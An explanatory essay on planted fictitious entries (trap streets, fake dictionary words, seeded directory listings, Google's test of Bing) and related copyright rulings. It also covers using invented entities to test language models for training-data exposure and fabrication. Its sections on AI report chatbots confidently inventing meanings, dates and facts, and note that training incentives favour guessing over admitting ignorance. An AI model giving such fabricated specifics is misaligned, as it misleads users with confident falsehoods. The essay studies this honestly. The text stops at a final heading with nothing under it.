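# Planted fictitious entities as tests of copying, memorization and fabrication, from trap streets to AI systems

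## What an invented entity can reveal

A fictitious entry is a deliberately false item in a reference work, such as a street, a word or a person that does not exist. Publishers of maps, dictionaries and directories have long inserted such entries as traps, because a competitor who copies the work will probably copy the false item too. Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, followed the example of map-makers' fictitious streets and tried to build a trap that would show whether a developer had trained a model on a particular book. Other researchers ask a model about an invented thing that nobody has ever described, to see whether it makes up an answer or admits ignorance.

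Both kinds of test work because an invented thing has no independent source. Two map-makers can show the same real lake because each surveyed it, and a model can learn that lake's depth from any of many pages. If the lake is invented, the only source for it and its depth is what its inventor wrote.

Suppose a researcher invents Lake Veskarrow and publishes a web page saying that it is 173 metres deep and that Ilse Tarnholt discovered it in 1871. Lake Veskarrow is a planted entity, an invented thing that appears in a source someone might copy, train on or look up. The depth, name and year are its markers, arbitrary details that someone who hadn't seen the page could hardly guess. The researcher also invents Lake Ombrieth but publishes nothing about it. Lake Ombrieth is an unplanted entity, described nowhere until the researcher types a question about it. If a model says Lake Veskarrow is 173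 metres deep, the figure probably came from the page, but any depth it gives for Lake Ombrieth is made up. Stating specifics that no source supports is fabrication, which much of the literature calls hallucination.

An invented entity may still appear in a model's training data. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore separates synthetic entities, which no model can have encountered in training, from fictional ones, such as cities from novels, films and games, many of which probably have appeared in training data. A model that correctly describes a famous fictional city is recalling it, so a test that used such a city would mistakenly count recall as fabrication.

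### Where a model's answer comes from

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next word. During training, a computer goes through an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to give higher probability to the words that actually come next. Some of the text's content survives in the weights, but the model keeps no copy of the text as a file that anyone could open and search. *Memory in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, uses the term parametric memory for facts that are stored in the weights and that a model can use without any outside source.

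A system can also answer through retrieval. When a question arrives, the software around the model searches an external store, often the web, and adds what it finds to the prompt, as *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) explains. At least whoever runs the system can inspect the retrieved text. Knowledge in the weights is less transparent, as *Learning to Remember* (2026) notes, and an outsider can usually see only the model's answers.

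A correct answer about the invented lake is evidence of different things depending on whether it came from training or a web search. A chatbot with web search that answers 173 metres may have just fetched the page, in which case its answer is no evidence about training. A researcher who wants to test training therefore has to turn search off. To test whether a search tool reaches the page, the researcher can leave search on and ask a model whose training ended before the page went up.

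Training also explains why a fluent answer is no sign of knowledge. A model that has processed thousands of sentences about real lakes can write a similar one about a lake that never appeared in its training text. Models seldom make spelling or grammar errors because those patterns recur throughout the text, but arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. For such facts, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model trained only to predict the next word will fabricate at a rate of at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training text. The result assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, as this kind of training tends to make them. If 20% of birthdays occur once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts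 that occur once matters because it can be used to estimate how much the text leaves out, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. An invented lake that was never planted is the limiting case, because the text contains nothing about it.

Later stages of training reduce these errors but also encourage guessing. Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", while a guess is sometimes right, so a model that always guesses outscores an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. The people who rate answers for training also tend to prefer confident replies to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

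Fabricated answers can look entirely authoritative. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. An earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none in the right season.

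### What each kind of answer supports

Suppose the researcher asks a model how deep each lake is and who discovered it. For Lake Ombrieth, the researcher has also chosen a depth, a discoverer and a year but kept them in a private file, so a reply could in principle match them. Most replies will fall into one of four categories.

| | Repeats the markers | Gives other specifics | Says it does not exist | Says it does not know |
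|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Planted** (Lake Veskarrow) | Supports contact with the page. Undecided: whether through training or a search, and whether from the original page or a copy. | Supports fabrication. Undecided: whether the page was in the training data and left too weak a trace. | Supports the absence of any usable memory of the page. Undecided: whether the page was in the training data; the model may also have met a later exposure of the hoax. | Supports the same absence. Undecided: whether training missed the page, or included it without lasting effect, or whether the model held back a correct answer. |
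| **Unplanted** (Lake Ombrieth) | Supports a lucky guess or a leak of the private file. Undecided: which of the two. | Supports fabrication, with no competing explanation if the name is truly unused. Undecided: how often the model does the same with real but obscure lakes. | Supports a correct rejection. Undecided: whether the model denies every unfamiliar name, real ones included. | Supports appropriate abstention. Undecided: whether the model recognises a gap in its knowledge or is cautious about everything. |

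Fabrication is easiest to identify when a system gives specifics about an invented lake that was never planted. To mark an answer about a real lake wrong, somebody has to look up its true depth, which may be hard to find if the lake is obscure. An invented lake has no true depth to look up. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark that includes questions about made-up animals, plants, medicines and products, counts any information about them as hallucination. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) applies the same rule to more than 60,000 invented terms and names. The rule works only if the thing does not exist. *PHANTOMBENCH* accepts a name as non-existent if it has no exact match in a very large collection of text, which is strong evidence, but the collection may have missed a real thing with that name.

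Denials and admissions of ignorance are harder to interpret, so a researcher needs controls for comparison, either a real lake that the model should know or an invented one that nobody has planted. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), a study of how language models handle American case law, the models did well when asked whether various court cases existed. But every case was real, so a model that always answered yes would have done well too. In a second round with invented cases, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, accepted about 97% of the federal district court cases as real, which showed that it was answering yes to nearly all such cases, whether or not they existed. Llama 2, from Meta, accepted none, but a model that always answered no would have done the same, so its results on real cases are needed to tell whether it could distinguish them from invented ones.

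By the same reasoning, if a model gives the depth of the planted Lake Veskarrow as 173 metres, this is stronger evidence that it learned from the planted page when its figures for Lake Ombrieth are unrelated to those in the private file. The evidence is stronger still if older models, whose training ended before the page existed, never give 173 for Lake Veskarrow.

### How much a match is worth

"Means more" can be given a number. Forensic scientists face a similar problem when a fibre on a suspect's coat matches a carpet, since some fibres would match by coincidence. Under the Forensic Science Regulator's *Guidance* (2026), which applies in England and Wales, the preferred measure of the strength of such evidence is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the observation would be under each of two mutually exclusive accounts of what happened. For the lake, with web search switched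 off, the accounts are that the training data contained the page (or a copy of it) and that they did not:

likelihood ratio = P(match, if the page was in the training data) ÷ P(match, if it was not)

If, for illustration, a model trained on the page gives the right depth 30% of the time and a model not trained on it gives the right depth by chance 2% of the time, the likelihood ratio for one match is 0.30 ÷ 0.02 = 15.

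The ratio of 15 multiplies the odds supported by the other evidence; it is not itself the odds that the developer used the page. If the page sat on an obscure site and the odds of its inclusion were 1 to 20 beforehand, one match raises them to 15 to 20, a probability of about 43%. Confusing the ratio with the final odds is a common error in court, known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

Several matching markers are much stronger evidence than one. Suppose the discoverer and the year have the same two rates as the depth, and the matches are independent. Three matches then multiply the odds by 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375, raising them from 1:20 to about 169:1, a probability above 99%.

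That calculation depends heavily on the markers being independent. If the researcher asks for the depth three times and gets 173 each time, the result is close to one match, because a model that guesses the figure once may well guess it again. Counting the answers as three matches would be what the Forensic Science Regulator calls double-counting, in which treating related observations as separate overstates their combined weight. Dependence among the guesses also weakens the inference. If the discoverer's name suggests a country, and the country suggests a plausible date, a model that guesses one marker correctly is more likely to guess the next. Dependence that comes from memorization is not a problem, because a model that has memorized the whole page will tend to produce all three markers or none, which makes a triple match more probable if the page was in the training data.

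The chance rate may also be an unreliable baseline, because language models guess alike. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about concepts they had just made up, marking one of four options as correct. The researchers then put the questions to all 13 models in fresh sessions. Random guessing would score 25%, but the models picked the "correct" option on average 54% of the time on the questions they chose to answer. This rose to 86% when the question-writer had first composed a paragraph about the concept, even though the answering model never saw the paragraph. The "correct" option was often the longest, but that was not enough to explain such high scores. The researchers scored much lower on a sample of 340 questions.

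A trap built this way could mislead badly. Suppose a model trained on the invented paragraph would answer 90% of such questions correctly. Assuming a chance rate of 25% gives each correct answer a likelihood ratio of 3.6, but the measured rate of 86% gives about 1.05, which is practically no evidence. The 86% comes from models from 2023 and 2024. Current models may score higher or lower, which is a reason to measure their rate.

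Drawing markers at random avoids most of the trouble. Suppose a researcher lists fifty depths, picks one by lot and only then writes the page. A model not trained on the page may still favour some depths, giving each depth d on the list with probability q(d). Its chance of a match, averaged over the possible draws, is the sum of q(d) × 1/50 over the list. Since the q(d) add up to at most 1, that chance is at most 1 in 50, however strongly the model favours particular depths. If the discoverer and the year are also drawn separately from lists of fifty, the chance of guessing all three is at most 1 in 125,000. The draw can still land on a popular round number, so it is sensible to test the finished question on models that predate the page.

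A miss is much weaker evidence against training on the page than a match is for it. With the same illustrative rates, a model trained on the page fails to give the depth 70% of the time and an untrained one 98% of the time, so a miss has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.71. It lowers the odds that the model was trained on the page only from 1 to 20 to 1 to 28. Three independent misses lower them to about 1 to 55. If the model tends to remember either the whole page or none of it, the second and third misses add almost no evidence beyond the first.

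The assumed 30% may also be too high. Meeus and colleagues planted trap sentences in books used to train a fairly small model, with 1.3 billion weights, so they knew the model had processed them. Short and medium-length traps that appeared 100 times in a book were undetectable. Only long ones, of about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), repeated 1,000 times, gave a usable signal, and even then a planted sequence outscored an unplanted one in only about 75% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Larger models memorize more, but a single page about a lake is much harder to detect than a sentence repeated throughout a book. Most models that had trained once on the page about Lake Veskarrow would probably show no knowledge of it.

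## How reference works plant false entries

A publisher who suspects copying has an easier task than a researcher testing a language model, because a copied entry is visible in the rival's book or map. Writing the entry takes most of the skill, since it must look genuine enough for a copier to take it but do little harm to people who paid for an accurate work.

Part of making a planted entry look genuine is keeping it dull. In *Mountweazel*, an episode of her podcast about language, Zaltzman (2015) interviewed Eley Williams, who was finishing a doctorate on fake dictionary words. Williams thought an invented person could have some character but shouldn't be too interesting. The jungftak, if it was a trap, was a poor one by that standard. A wartime edition of Webster's New Twentieth Century Dictionary described it as a Persian bird whose male had only a right wing and whose female had only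 a left, so the two had to hook together to fly.

A fake entry does no harm if nobody has reason to look it up, according to World Wide Words' *Nihilartikel*. This applies more to encyclopedias than to maps, because a driver can come across a false street while looking for a real one. Map-makers therefore tend to alter small details. *Trap Streets* (Bridle, 2012) lists kinks in rivers, extra buildings, exaggerated bends in roads and changes to the minor digits of coordinates.

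An honest competitor must also be unable to find the entry in any other source. Paper streets, which were planned but never built, fail this requirement because they can remain on official city maps. Two map-makers who each consult the city's records may therefore show the same non-existent street without either having copied the other.

Finally, the publisher has to record what it invented and when, or its own staff may be unable to tell a trap from a mistake. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Catalog of Errors*, a volunteer-run list of faults in commercial maps, includes a street in Bath that Ordnance Survey, Britain's national mapping agency, spells Clarkes Way in one product and Clarks Way in another. The extra letter would make a good trap, but when somebody wrote to Ordnance Survey about it, the agency referred the matter to its technical staff, as one would expect with an ordinary error.

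A publisher needs more traps to catch a rival who copies only a small part of the work. If a rival copies 5% of the entries at random, a single trap has a 5% chance of appearing in the copy, but with eighty traps the chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.95⁸⁰, or about 98%. One invented word in a dictionary will reveal wholesale copying but usually won't expose a rival who borrows a few hundred definitions. Maps have room for many more traps. Kett's *As a Matter of Fact*, a law review comment on fictitious entries, describes a dispute in which 81 traps from one American map company, Alexandria Drafting, had turned up on a competitor's maps.

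### Streets, numbers and decoy names

The usual trap on a street map is a short, invented dead-end road. Google Maps showed Moat Lane in north London branching off a cul-de-sac called Clandon Gardens, but satellite pictures show trees, gardens and a house along its route. An A–Z map of Bristol has a cul-de-sac named Lye Close, but Bridle could not find it in the map's index or in the city. A map-maker can also give a real road a false name. A 2002 A–Z map of Manchester labels Dickinson Street "Philpott St".

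In mathematical tables, a wrong final digit can also expose copying. Boing Boing (2011) states that old books of logarithms included intentional errors. The best-known admission is in the preface to Chambers's mathematical tables of 1964, which says that the errors known to exist "form an uncomfortable trap for any would-be plagiarist", but does not say whether the compiler planted them or found them and left them in.

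Numerical tables are well suited to planted false entries, as the base-10 logarithm of 2 shows. Its value is 0.30102999..., which a six-figure table should give as 0.301030. If a compiler prints 0.301031 instead, a user's result will be off by about 2 parts in a million, which few users would notice. A rival who calculates the value and rounds it gets 0.301030, and one who drops the later digits gets 0.301029. Neither method produces 0.301031, so several such matches between two tables would be hard to explain without copying.

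Live data can include a much larger error, because a false reading quickly goes out of date. In August 2008 the Slovak Hydrometeorological Institute suspected that a commercial website, meteo.sk, was copying its measurements. The institute changed the temperature it reported for the mountain Chopok from 9.5 °C to 1 °C, and meteo.sk soon showed 1 °C too.

Directories are an equally simple place to hide false entries, since few people will ever call an invented subscriber. Kett mentions a telephone directory with thousands of listings, including four invented ones that a rival publisher copied along with real ones. Mailing lists allow a more active trap, in which the owner adds a made-up name at a real address where a colleague collects the post. If a customer who paid to use the list once sends a second mailing, the owner learns of it without inspecting anyone's database. When the owner spells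 the name differently for each customer, the spelling also shows whose copy the sender used.

Merely suspecting that a work contains such entries may deter people from copying it. A 2009 Guardian article, quoted by World Wide Words, reported that people distrusted PostZon, Royal Mail's postcode database, because they feared it contained deliberate errors for identifying unlicensed users.

A trap does not have to contain anything false. In 2019 the lyrics website Genius said it had caught Google displaying its transcriptions. Genius had kept the lyrics correct but mixed straight and curly marks in some songs so that the apostrophes spelled "Red Handed" in Morse code.

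### The best-known cases

The fictitious entry that gave the practice its name was at least half a joke. The New Columbia Encyclopedia of 1975 included a biography of Lillian Virginia Mountweazel, which *Esquivalence and Other Mountweazels* (2005) reproduces. According to the entry, she was born in Bangs, Ohio, in 1942, gave up fountain design for photography, received government grants to photograph New York City buses, Parisian cemeteries and rural American mailboxes, and died at 31 in an explosion while on assignment for *Combustibles* magazine. An editor of the encyclopedia later explained that planting a fake entry to catch plagiarists was a tradition in the trade, but there seems to be no known case of a rival encyclopedia copying this one. Mountweazel became famous in August 2005, when Henry Alford used her name in The New Yorker as a general word for such entries.

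The trap Alford wrote about has better evidence of success. The New Oxford American Dictionary had included *esquivalience* since 2001, defining it as the wilful avoidance of one's official responsibilities and suggesting that it came from the French *esquiver*, to dodge. When word got out that the second edition contained a fake entry beginning with *e*, Alford went through all 3,128 candidates and narrowed them to six. Some of the real words on his list, such as *electrofish* and *eurocreep*, look at least as doubtful as the invented one. He then consulted experts. Kett says he consulted nine, seven of whom picked *esquivalience*, while Curzan (2014), in *Dictionaries and the idea of “real words”*, says he consulted six. Erin McKean, the dictionary's editor-in-chief, confirmed the answer and compared the trap to "tagging and releasing giant turtles".

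The word had turned up on Dictionary.com, which credited it to Webster's New Millennium Dictionary of English, a work from the same publishing group, and later removed it. This is good evidence that somebody had copied the entry without checking it. Later sightings are much weaker evidence of copying. Boing Boing found three definitions on Google Dictionary in 2011, but by then anyone could have learned the word from press coverage of the hoax. Christine Lindberg, the editor who invented it, told the Chicago Tribune that she used it regularly herself. Wiktionary cites the word on page 591 of the dictionary's third edition, from 2010, so the publisher did not withdraw it at once.

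Agloe, in New York State, was certainly meant as a trap, but much of its story is poorly documented. General Drafting, which made road maps for the oil company Esso, placed the town at a junction of dirt roads in the Catskill Mountains. Its name mixes the initials of Otto G. Lindberg, the company's director, and Ernest Alpers, his assistant. In the popular version, which Robert Krulwich tells in WRVO's *An Imaginary Town Becomes Real, Then Not. True Story* (2014), Agloe appeared a few years later on a map by Rand McNally, a much larger firm. Lindberg accused Rand McNally of copying. Its lawyers answered that there was an Agloe General Store on the spot, whose owners had taken the name from Esso's map.

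Krulwich only presumes that Rand McNally won. In NHPR's *With 'Paper Towns,' Author John Green Reopens Search For Agloe, N.Y* (2015), the novelist John Green, who set part of a book in Agloe, says it had two houses as well as the store, but that he found only a field and a barn. Neither account names a court or cites a judgment. Rand McNally has since told the story too, in *Ask a Cartographer*, but its passage about the lawyers' defence follows Krulwich's almost word for word, so it hardly counts as independent confirmation.

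Earlier evidence is weaker. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Can you spot a town that isn't?* (1999), a map-maker recalled only hearing of an Agloe on an Esso map of the 1920s. In 2002, the cartographer Frank Brown told road map collectors the story of the store. A local newspaper recorded the incorporation of Agloe Lodge Farms in May 1930, and the company renamed a fishing lodge in the area Agloe Lodge. Longtime residents have said there was never a general store, so the real business at Agloe was probably a lodge. A lodge would have spoiled the trap just as well, because once a company near the junction was using the name, a map-maker could have found Agloe without looking at Lindberg's map.

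Beatosu and Goblu, two fictitious towns in the Ohio portion of Michigan's official state map of 1978–79, were a prank. Their names stand for "Beat OSU" (Ohio State University) and "Go Blue", a University of Michigan cheer. Peter Fletcher, a Michigan graduate who chaired the state highway commission, admitted asking a cartographer to add them. A fellow graduate had teased him because the state's Mackinac Bridge was painted in the colours of another rival, Michigan State, according to Futility Closet's *A Personal Touch* (2011).

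The prank reached 3 million maps, according to *How One Prankster Added ‘Goblu’ and ‘Beatosu’ to the Ohio Map* (Moorehouse, 2026). *Michigan Official Maps*, a collectors' guide, records that the state soon issued a second version without the towns. There is no firm evidence that anyone copied the towns. In a thread on a road enthusiasts' forum (Scott5114, 2009), one poster vaguely remembered seeing them in an old Rand McNally atlas, and another replied that only the state's own map had ever shown them.

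### Denials, mistakes and innocent carriers

Publishers seldom admit to using traps, because doing so makes the traps useless and reveals to customers that the work contains false information. A Rand McNally spokesman told The Christian Science Monitor that the company did not create or use fictitious places. The company has also admitted that Champion, a regional map firm it bought, planted a trap at least once, according to The Straight Dope's *Do maps have copyright traps to permit detection of unauthorized copies*.

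Ordnance Survey's denial is more specific. In 2001 the Automobile Association, a British motoring organisation, agreed to pay Ordnance Survey £20 million to settle a dispute over copied maps. Ordnance Survey's chief executive, Vanessa Lawrence, said that the agency had recognised its work by design features and did not use deliberate mistakes, which would mislead customers. The features included road widths. Geography Realm's *Map Traps* nevertheless credits the agency with planting small deliberate errors. Bridle is wary of the denial, arguing that publishers disown traps in public but acknowledge them in closed legal proceedings. That argument is a reason for doubt, but it includes no example of an Ordnance Survey trap.

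Retellings can also get simple facts wrong. The Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute, says the editors of the New Oxford American Dictionary revealed in 2015 that *esquivalience* was fake, but McKean had already confirmed this in 2005.

An accidental error can expose copying just as a planted one can. In 1934 Webster's New International Dictionary printed *dord* as a word meaning density, after someone misread "D or d", a note about an abbreviation. The publisher discovered the mistake in 1939, but other dictionaries went on printing *dord* for years. Rupert Hughes's *Music Lovers' Encyclopedia* of 1903 ended with *zzxjoanw*, supposedly a Maori drum, although Maori has no *z*, *x* or *j*. According to World Wide Words, at least two popular books on word origins repeat it in earnest. The entry may have been only a joke, but more people are known to have copied it than copied the Mountweazel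 entry.

The company caught with a false entry may not be the one that copied it. Google Maps showed Moat Lane because it drew on data from Tele Atlas, a mapping company, and the Goethe-Institut notes that Google was using that data legally. If Moat Lane was a trap, anyone who accused Google of copying it would have accused the wrong company. A false entry can also spread through many companies. Argleton, a settlement that Google Maps placed among empty fields in Lancashire, appeared on websites offering hotels, jobs, flats and weather forecasts there, presumably because those sites relied on a database. It remains unclear whether Argleton began as a trap or as a misspelling of nearby Aughton.

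### Google's test of Bing

In 2010 Google's engineers became suspicious of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, because of how it handled a misspelling of *tarsorrhaphy*, an operation on the eyelids. Google corrected the spelling and returned pages about the operation. Bing later began to return Google's first result for the misspelled query without offering the correction, so it was hard to see how Bing had connected the misspelling to that page.

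Google then set its own trap by choosing about 100 strings that practically nobody would search for, such as "hiybbprqag", and making its search engine return an unrelated web page as the top result for each. The page for "hiybbprqag" was about seating at a Los Angeles theatre. Around twenty engineers searched Google for the strings on laptops running Microsoft's Internet Explorer and the Bing Toolbar, with data-sharing features switched on, and clicked on the planted results. Within weeks, nine of the planted pages had appeared at the top of Bing's results for the same strings.

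When Google published the test in February 2011, it accused Bing of copying its search results. Microsoft denied this. Harry Shum, who led Bing's development, said that Bing used more than 1,000 signals to rank pages, and that one of them was what consenting users clicked on across the web. On this account, Google's engineers had typed "hiybbprqag" and clicked through to a page about a theatre, and Bing had learned the association from their clicks.

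Coincidence could not explain the nine matches, so the pairings must have passed from Google to Bing, but that would be expected under both companies' accounts. Because the strings were nonsense, Bing had almost no other information about what the queries meant, and the clicks had an unusually strong effect. For an ordinary search, the same signal would have competed with hundreds of others, so nine successes in 100 are weak evidence of how far Bing relied on Google for everyday queries. Typing a second set of strings into Google without clicking any result would have helped to distinguish the two accounts. If the pages Google paired with those strings had also appeared on Bing, Microsoft could not have attributed them to users' clicks.

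## What courts have made of planted entries

Google made its evidence against Bing public but did not take it to court. If it had sued for copyright infringement, proving that Bing copied the planted results would not have been enough. Judge Gawthrop (1997) explained in *Alexandria Drafting Co. v. Andrew H. Amsterdam* that an American claimant must also show that the copied material was original and that the defendant took a substantial amount of it. Several publishers whose traps exposed copying have lost because the defendant had not taken anything the law protects.

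Courts do value planted entries as evidence of copying. Copiers seldom confess, so a claimant usually has to show that the rival had access to the work and produced something very similar. With maps, similarity alone proves little, because Gawthrop found that even a professional cartographer generally can't tell which source a map's details came from by looking at it. A planted entry that reappears in a rival's map can show the source.

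### From trap initials to invented subscribers

In *Rockford Map Publishers v. Directory Service Company* (1985), the federal appeals court in Chicago ruled for a mapmaker that had planted false entries. Rockford's maps showed who owned each parcel of land in a rural county. Rockford had given some owners false middle initials that spelled "Rockford Map Inc." when read down the map, and the initials reappeared on Directory Service's map. Directory Service had started from Rockford's maps and updated them. It argued that Rockford had put too little work into the maps to deserve protection. The court disagreed, saying that copyright depends on what an author adds, however quickly. It said a rival could check its own completed research against Rockford's maps but could not start from them.

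Other courts of the time protected the labour of gathering facts for its own sake, an approach known as "sweat of the brow". In those courts, a publisher who could show that a rival had started from its compilation had proved most of its case.

Fred Worth, who wrote encyclopedias of trivia, lost his case in California. He had invented a first name, Philip, for the television detective Columbo, and the board game Trivial Pursuit included a question with that answer. The game's makers admitted using Worth's books, so the planted name added little as evidence. In *Worth v. Selchow & Righter* (1987), the appeals court held that they were free to take facts from the books. The makers had not taken Worth's alphabetical arrangement, since the game spread its questions over cards by subject.

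The Supreme Court ended the sweat-of-the-brow approach in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991). Rural, a Kansas telephone company, had refused to license its subscriber listings to Feist, which published a directory for a wider area. Feist used them anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's. Four of these were for subscribers Rural had invented to detect copying, so Feist had clearly copied them from Rural.

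Rural still lost. The Court held that copyright protects original expression, that facts are not original to the person who finds them, and that listing subscribers alphabetically involves no creativity. A compiler can hold copyright in an original selection or arrangement of facts, but others may use the facts themselves. The Court treated all 1,309 listings as data that did not originate with Rural, although Rural had invented four of them. It did not consider whether those four deserved different treatment.

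### A taxi guide with approximate addresses

Judge Nickerson (1992) faced that question a year later in a New York federal court, in *Nester's Map & Guide Corp. v. Hagstrom Map Co.* Nester had published a guide for the city's taxi drivers since 1978. Part of it listed cross streets along the main avenues with a building number for each, so that drivers could tell roughly where an address was. The author, Lewis Nesterman, had approximated most of the numbers, partly to make them easier to remember and partly to detect copying, but they were still close enough for a driver to find the building.

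Hagstrom, a map publisher, bought many copies of Nester's guide and published its own in 1988. For the purposes of the motion before the court, it conceded that it had copied material in its street section from Nester's, so the dispute was about what it had taken. Nester suggested that its numbers were invented and should be protected like any other fiction.

Nickerson rejected this. He reasoned that if false facts mixed in with true ones counted as fiction, anyone who reused the true ones would risk infringing copyright by repeating a false one. He therefore treated Nester's invented numbers as if they were facts.

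Nester nevertheless won on the street section. Nesterman had space for only some of the cross streets, so he picked those he thought most useful to a driver, at irregular intervals, and assigned a number to each. Nickerson held that this combination of selection and numbering was original and that Hagstrom had copied it. Hagstrom objected that it had used fewer than half of Nester's addresses, since its guide had 422 and Nester's had 920. But nearly everything in Hagstrom's street section came from Nester's, and in Nickerson's view a copier who takes the principle behind a selection is liable even if they take only part of the list.

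A second set of inaccurate numbers, the distances in the table of fares to places outside the city, did not help Nester. Nesterman had measured them with a ruler on a map, and Nickerson considered them facts, however rough, because no scheme lay behind the inaccuracy. In any case, Hagstrom's distances often differed from Nester's, and its fares always did.

Nickerson refused to protect the building numbers as inventions, yet he cited the assignment of approximate numbers as part of what made the list creative. The most likely explanation is that the numbers were part of a plan for the whole table. A single false street on a map is not part of such a plan, so *Nester's* is unlikely to help a map-maker whose rival has copied only the traps and the real streets around them.

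### Eighty-one traps and no infringement

Alexandria Drafting, known as ADC, was such a map-maker. Its street atlases of the Philadelphia region contained about 200 trap streets, and it sued Franklin Maps, a local firm with six employees, after finding some of them in Franklin's products. Gawthrop counted 81 traps across five Franklin publications, counting a few more than once because they appeared in more than one publication. Franklin's owner, Andrew Amsterdam, also admitted that his staff must have copied from ADC. Gawthrop called the copying "clear, beyond cavil".

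Kenneth Easterday, ADC's chief investigator, had previously led the drafting of Franklin's 1993 atlas, tracing details from ADC's maps on a light table. In 1994 he went to work for ADC, where he searched Franklin's maps for ADC's traps.

His account of the tracing also shows how traps can fail to expose large-scale copying. Federal and regional planning maps had supplied about 60% of the information in the 1993 atlas, and most of the rest came from ADC. Yet Easterday found only four traps in it. He said that he had traced ADC's details after verifying them in another source or by driving through the area, which would eliminate most streets that don't exist. The 1995 edition contained 29 traps, which Amsterdam blamed on Easterday's sloppy updating. The number of traps in a copy may therefore reflect the copier's care more than the amount copied.

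Gawthrop found that Franklin had copied, then considered whether copyright protected any of the copied material. He followed Nickerson on the traps and held that copying false facts is not infringement. He reasoned that copyright does not protect the names of real places, so it could not protect invented ones, and that whether a road exists is a fact, which copyright does not protect.

ADC also had evidence from how streets were aligned on the page. When draftsmen add a new housing development to a map by hand, they tilt it slightly, and two people working from the same plan are very unlikely to tilt it identically. Easterday reported about 800 similarities in street alignment and the position of symbols in the 1993 atlas alone. Gawthrop accepted that an exact match in alignment was a telltale sign of copying. But the draftsmen had been trying to reproduce the plan accurately, and he did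 not think a slip of the pencil was original expression, so these accidental traps helped ADC no more than the deliberate ones had.

Gawthrop found that Franklin had copied only one protected element. Where a development had too many small streets to label, ADC numbered them and printed a list of their names nearby. Franklin had reproduced one list of eighteen roads almost exactly, and the order of the names could count as an original arrangement. Gawthrop compared this to copying one undistinguished sentence from a book, which is too little to infringe, and gave judgment for Franklin.

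By then, the lawsuit had led Franklin to remove ADC's trap streets from its negatives, which made its maps more accurate. Franklin did not change the alignments, because Amsterdam believed they were facts.

### Copyright estoppel

The principle that Hagstrom used against Nester is called copyright estoppel. An author who presents a work to the public as factual cannot later claim the fuller protection that fiction receives by saying that parts of it were made up. In *Corbello v. Valli* (2020), a case about the musical *Jersey Boys*, the federal appeals court for the western states renamed it the asserted truths doctrine. Ordinary estoppel protects someone who was harmed by relying on a statement, and the court did not require a defendant to prove such reliance.

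The doctrine applies to traps almost by definition, since a street marked as fictional would catch nobody.

Nickerson's reason for the rule was that facts must be able to circulate, and his point is stronger because copyright infringement does not depend on intent. If a trap were protected, a historian who innocently repeated it could be liable along with a pirate who had copied the whole book. Protecting traps would also give compilers a way to avoid the limits set by *Feist*. Rural could not own its subscribers' names, but it might have controlled the use of its directory by hiding invented subscribers among them, since nobody who copied the list could have told which names to leave out.

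The objection to this rule is that it favours people who profit from others' work. ADC spent over $500,000 on its Philadelphia map books, and drawing a page from scratch cost about $3,000. Franklin's 1993 atlas cost an estimated $250,000. Gawthrop acknowledged that such thin protection might discourage publishers from compiling useful maps, but said that *Feist* appeared to require it.

This is a serious objection to *Feist*, but it has less force against copyright estoppel. If courts treated trap streets as tiny works of fiction, ADC would hold copyright in about 200 dead ends, but a rival who identified and deleted them could keep every real street that ADC had paid to survey. Protecting the traps would therefore punish only careless copiers. If the aim is to reward the labour of collecting facts, a law that protects the collection would do so more directly.

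### Britain and the European Union

European law has such a protection, but Ordnance Survey's dispute with the Automobile Association did not test it, because the two settled for £20 million in 2001 without a judgment. The settlement shows that evidence of copying can be worth a lot of money, but it gives little idea of how a court would have treated a trap, because Ordnance Survey denied using any.

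The EU created the database right in a 1996 directive, and Britain has kept its own version since leaving the EU. The right belongs to whoever makes a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database. For fifteen years, the owner can stop others from extracting or reusing all or a substantial part of those contents, even if their arrangement involves no creativity. Rural's alphabetical directory might have qualified if Rural had made that kind of investment.

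In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004), the European Court of Justice interpreted that condition strictly, holding that money spent on creating data does not count, unlike money spent on collecting data that already exist. Inventing false entries therefore does not help a publisher qualify for the database right. The court also held that a defendant can infringe by taking the contents indirectly, through somebody else's copy. This helps a publisher whose false entry turns up several copies removed from the original, though the publisher may still have to trace the chain of copying.

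Because the right covers a substantial part of the contents, false entries can help prove liability as well as copying. Suppose a publisher scatters forty false records at random through a mailing list and thirty turn up in a rival's list. The best estimate is that the rival took about three-quarters of the records. The estimate is wrong if the rival took only one category, such as dentists, and the false records were concentrated there. It is also too low if the rival removed false records, as Easterday's checking probably did.

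In *Beechwood House Publishing v Guardian Products*, heard in England's Patents County Court, the publisher of a database of contacts at doctors' surgeries had planted false records, known in the trade as seeds. Marketing material for Guardian Products reached the seeds, suggesting that the mailing list came from Beechwood's database. The court found that the database right had been infringed. Beechwood needed the seeds only to connect the mailing to a collection that the law already protected, so it did not have to own them as works of fiction.

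### The apostrophes at Genius

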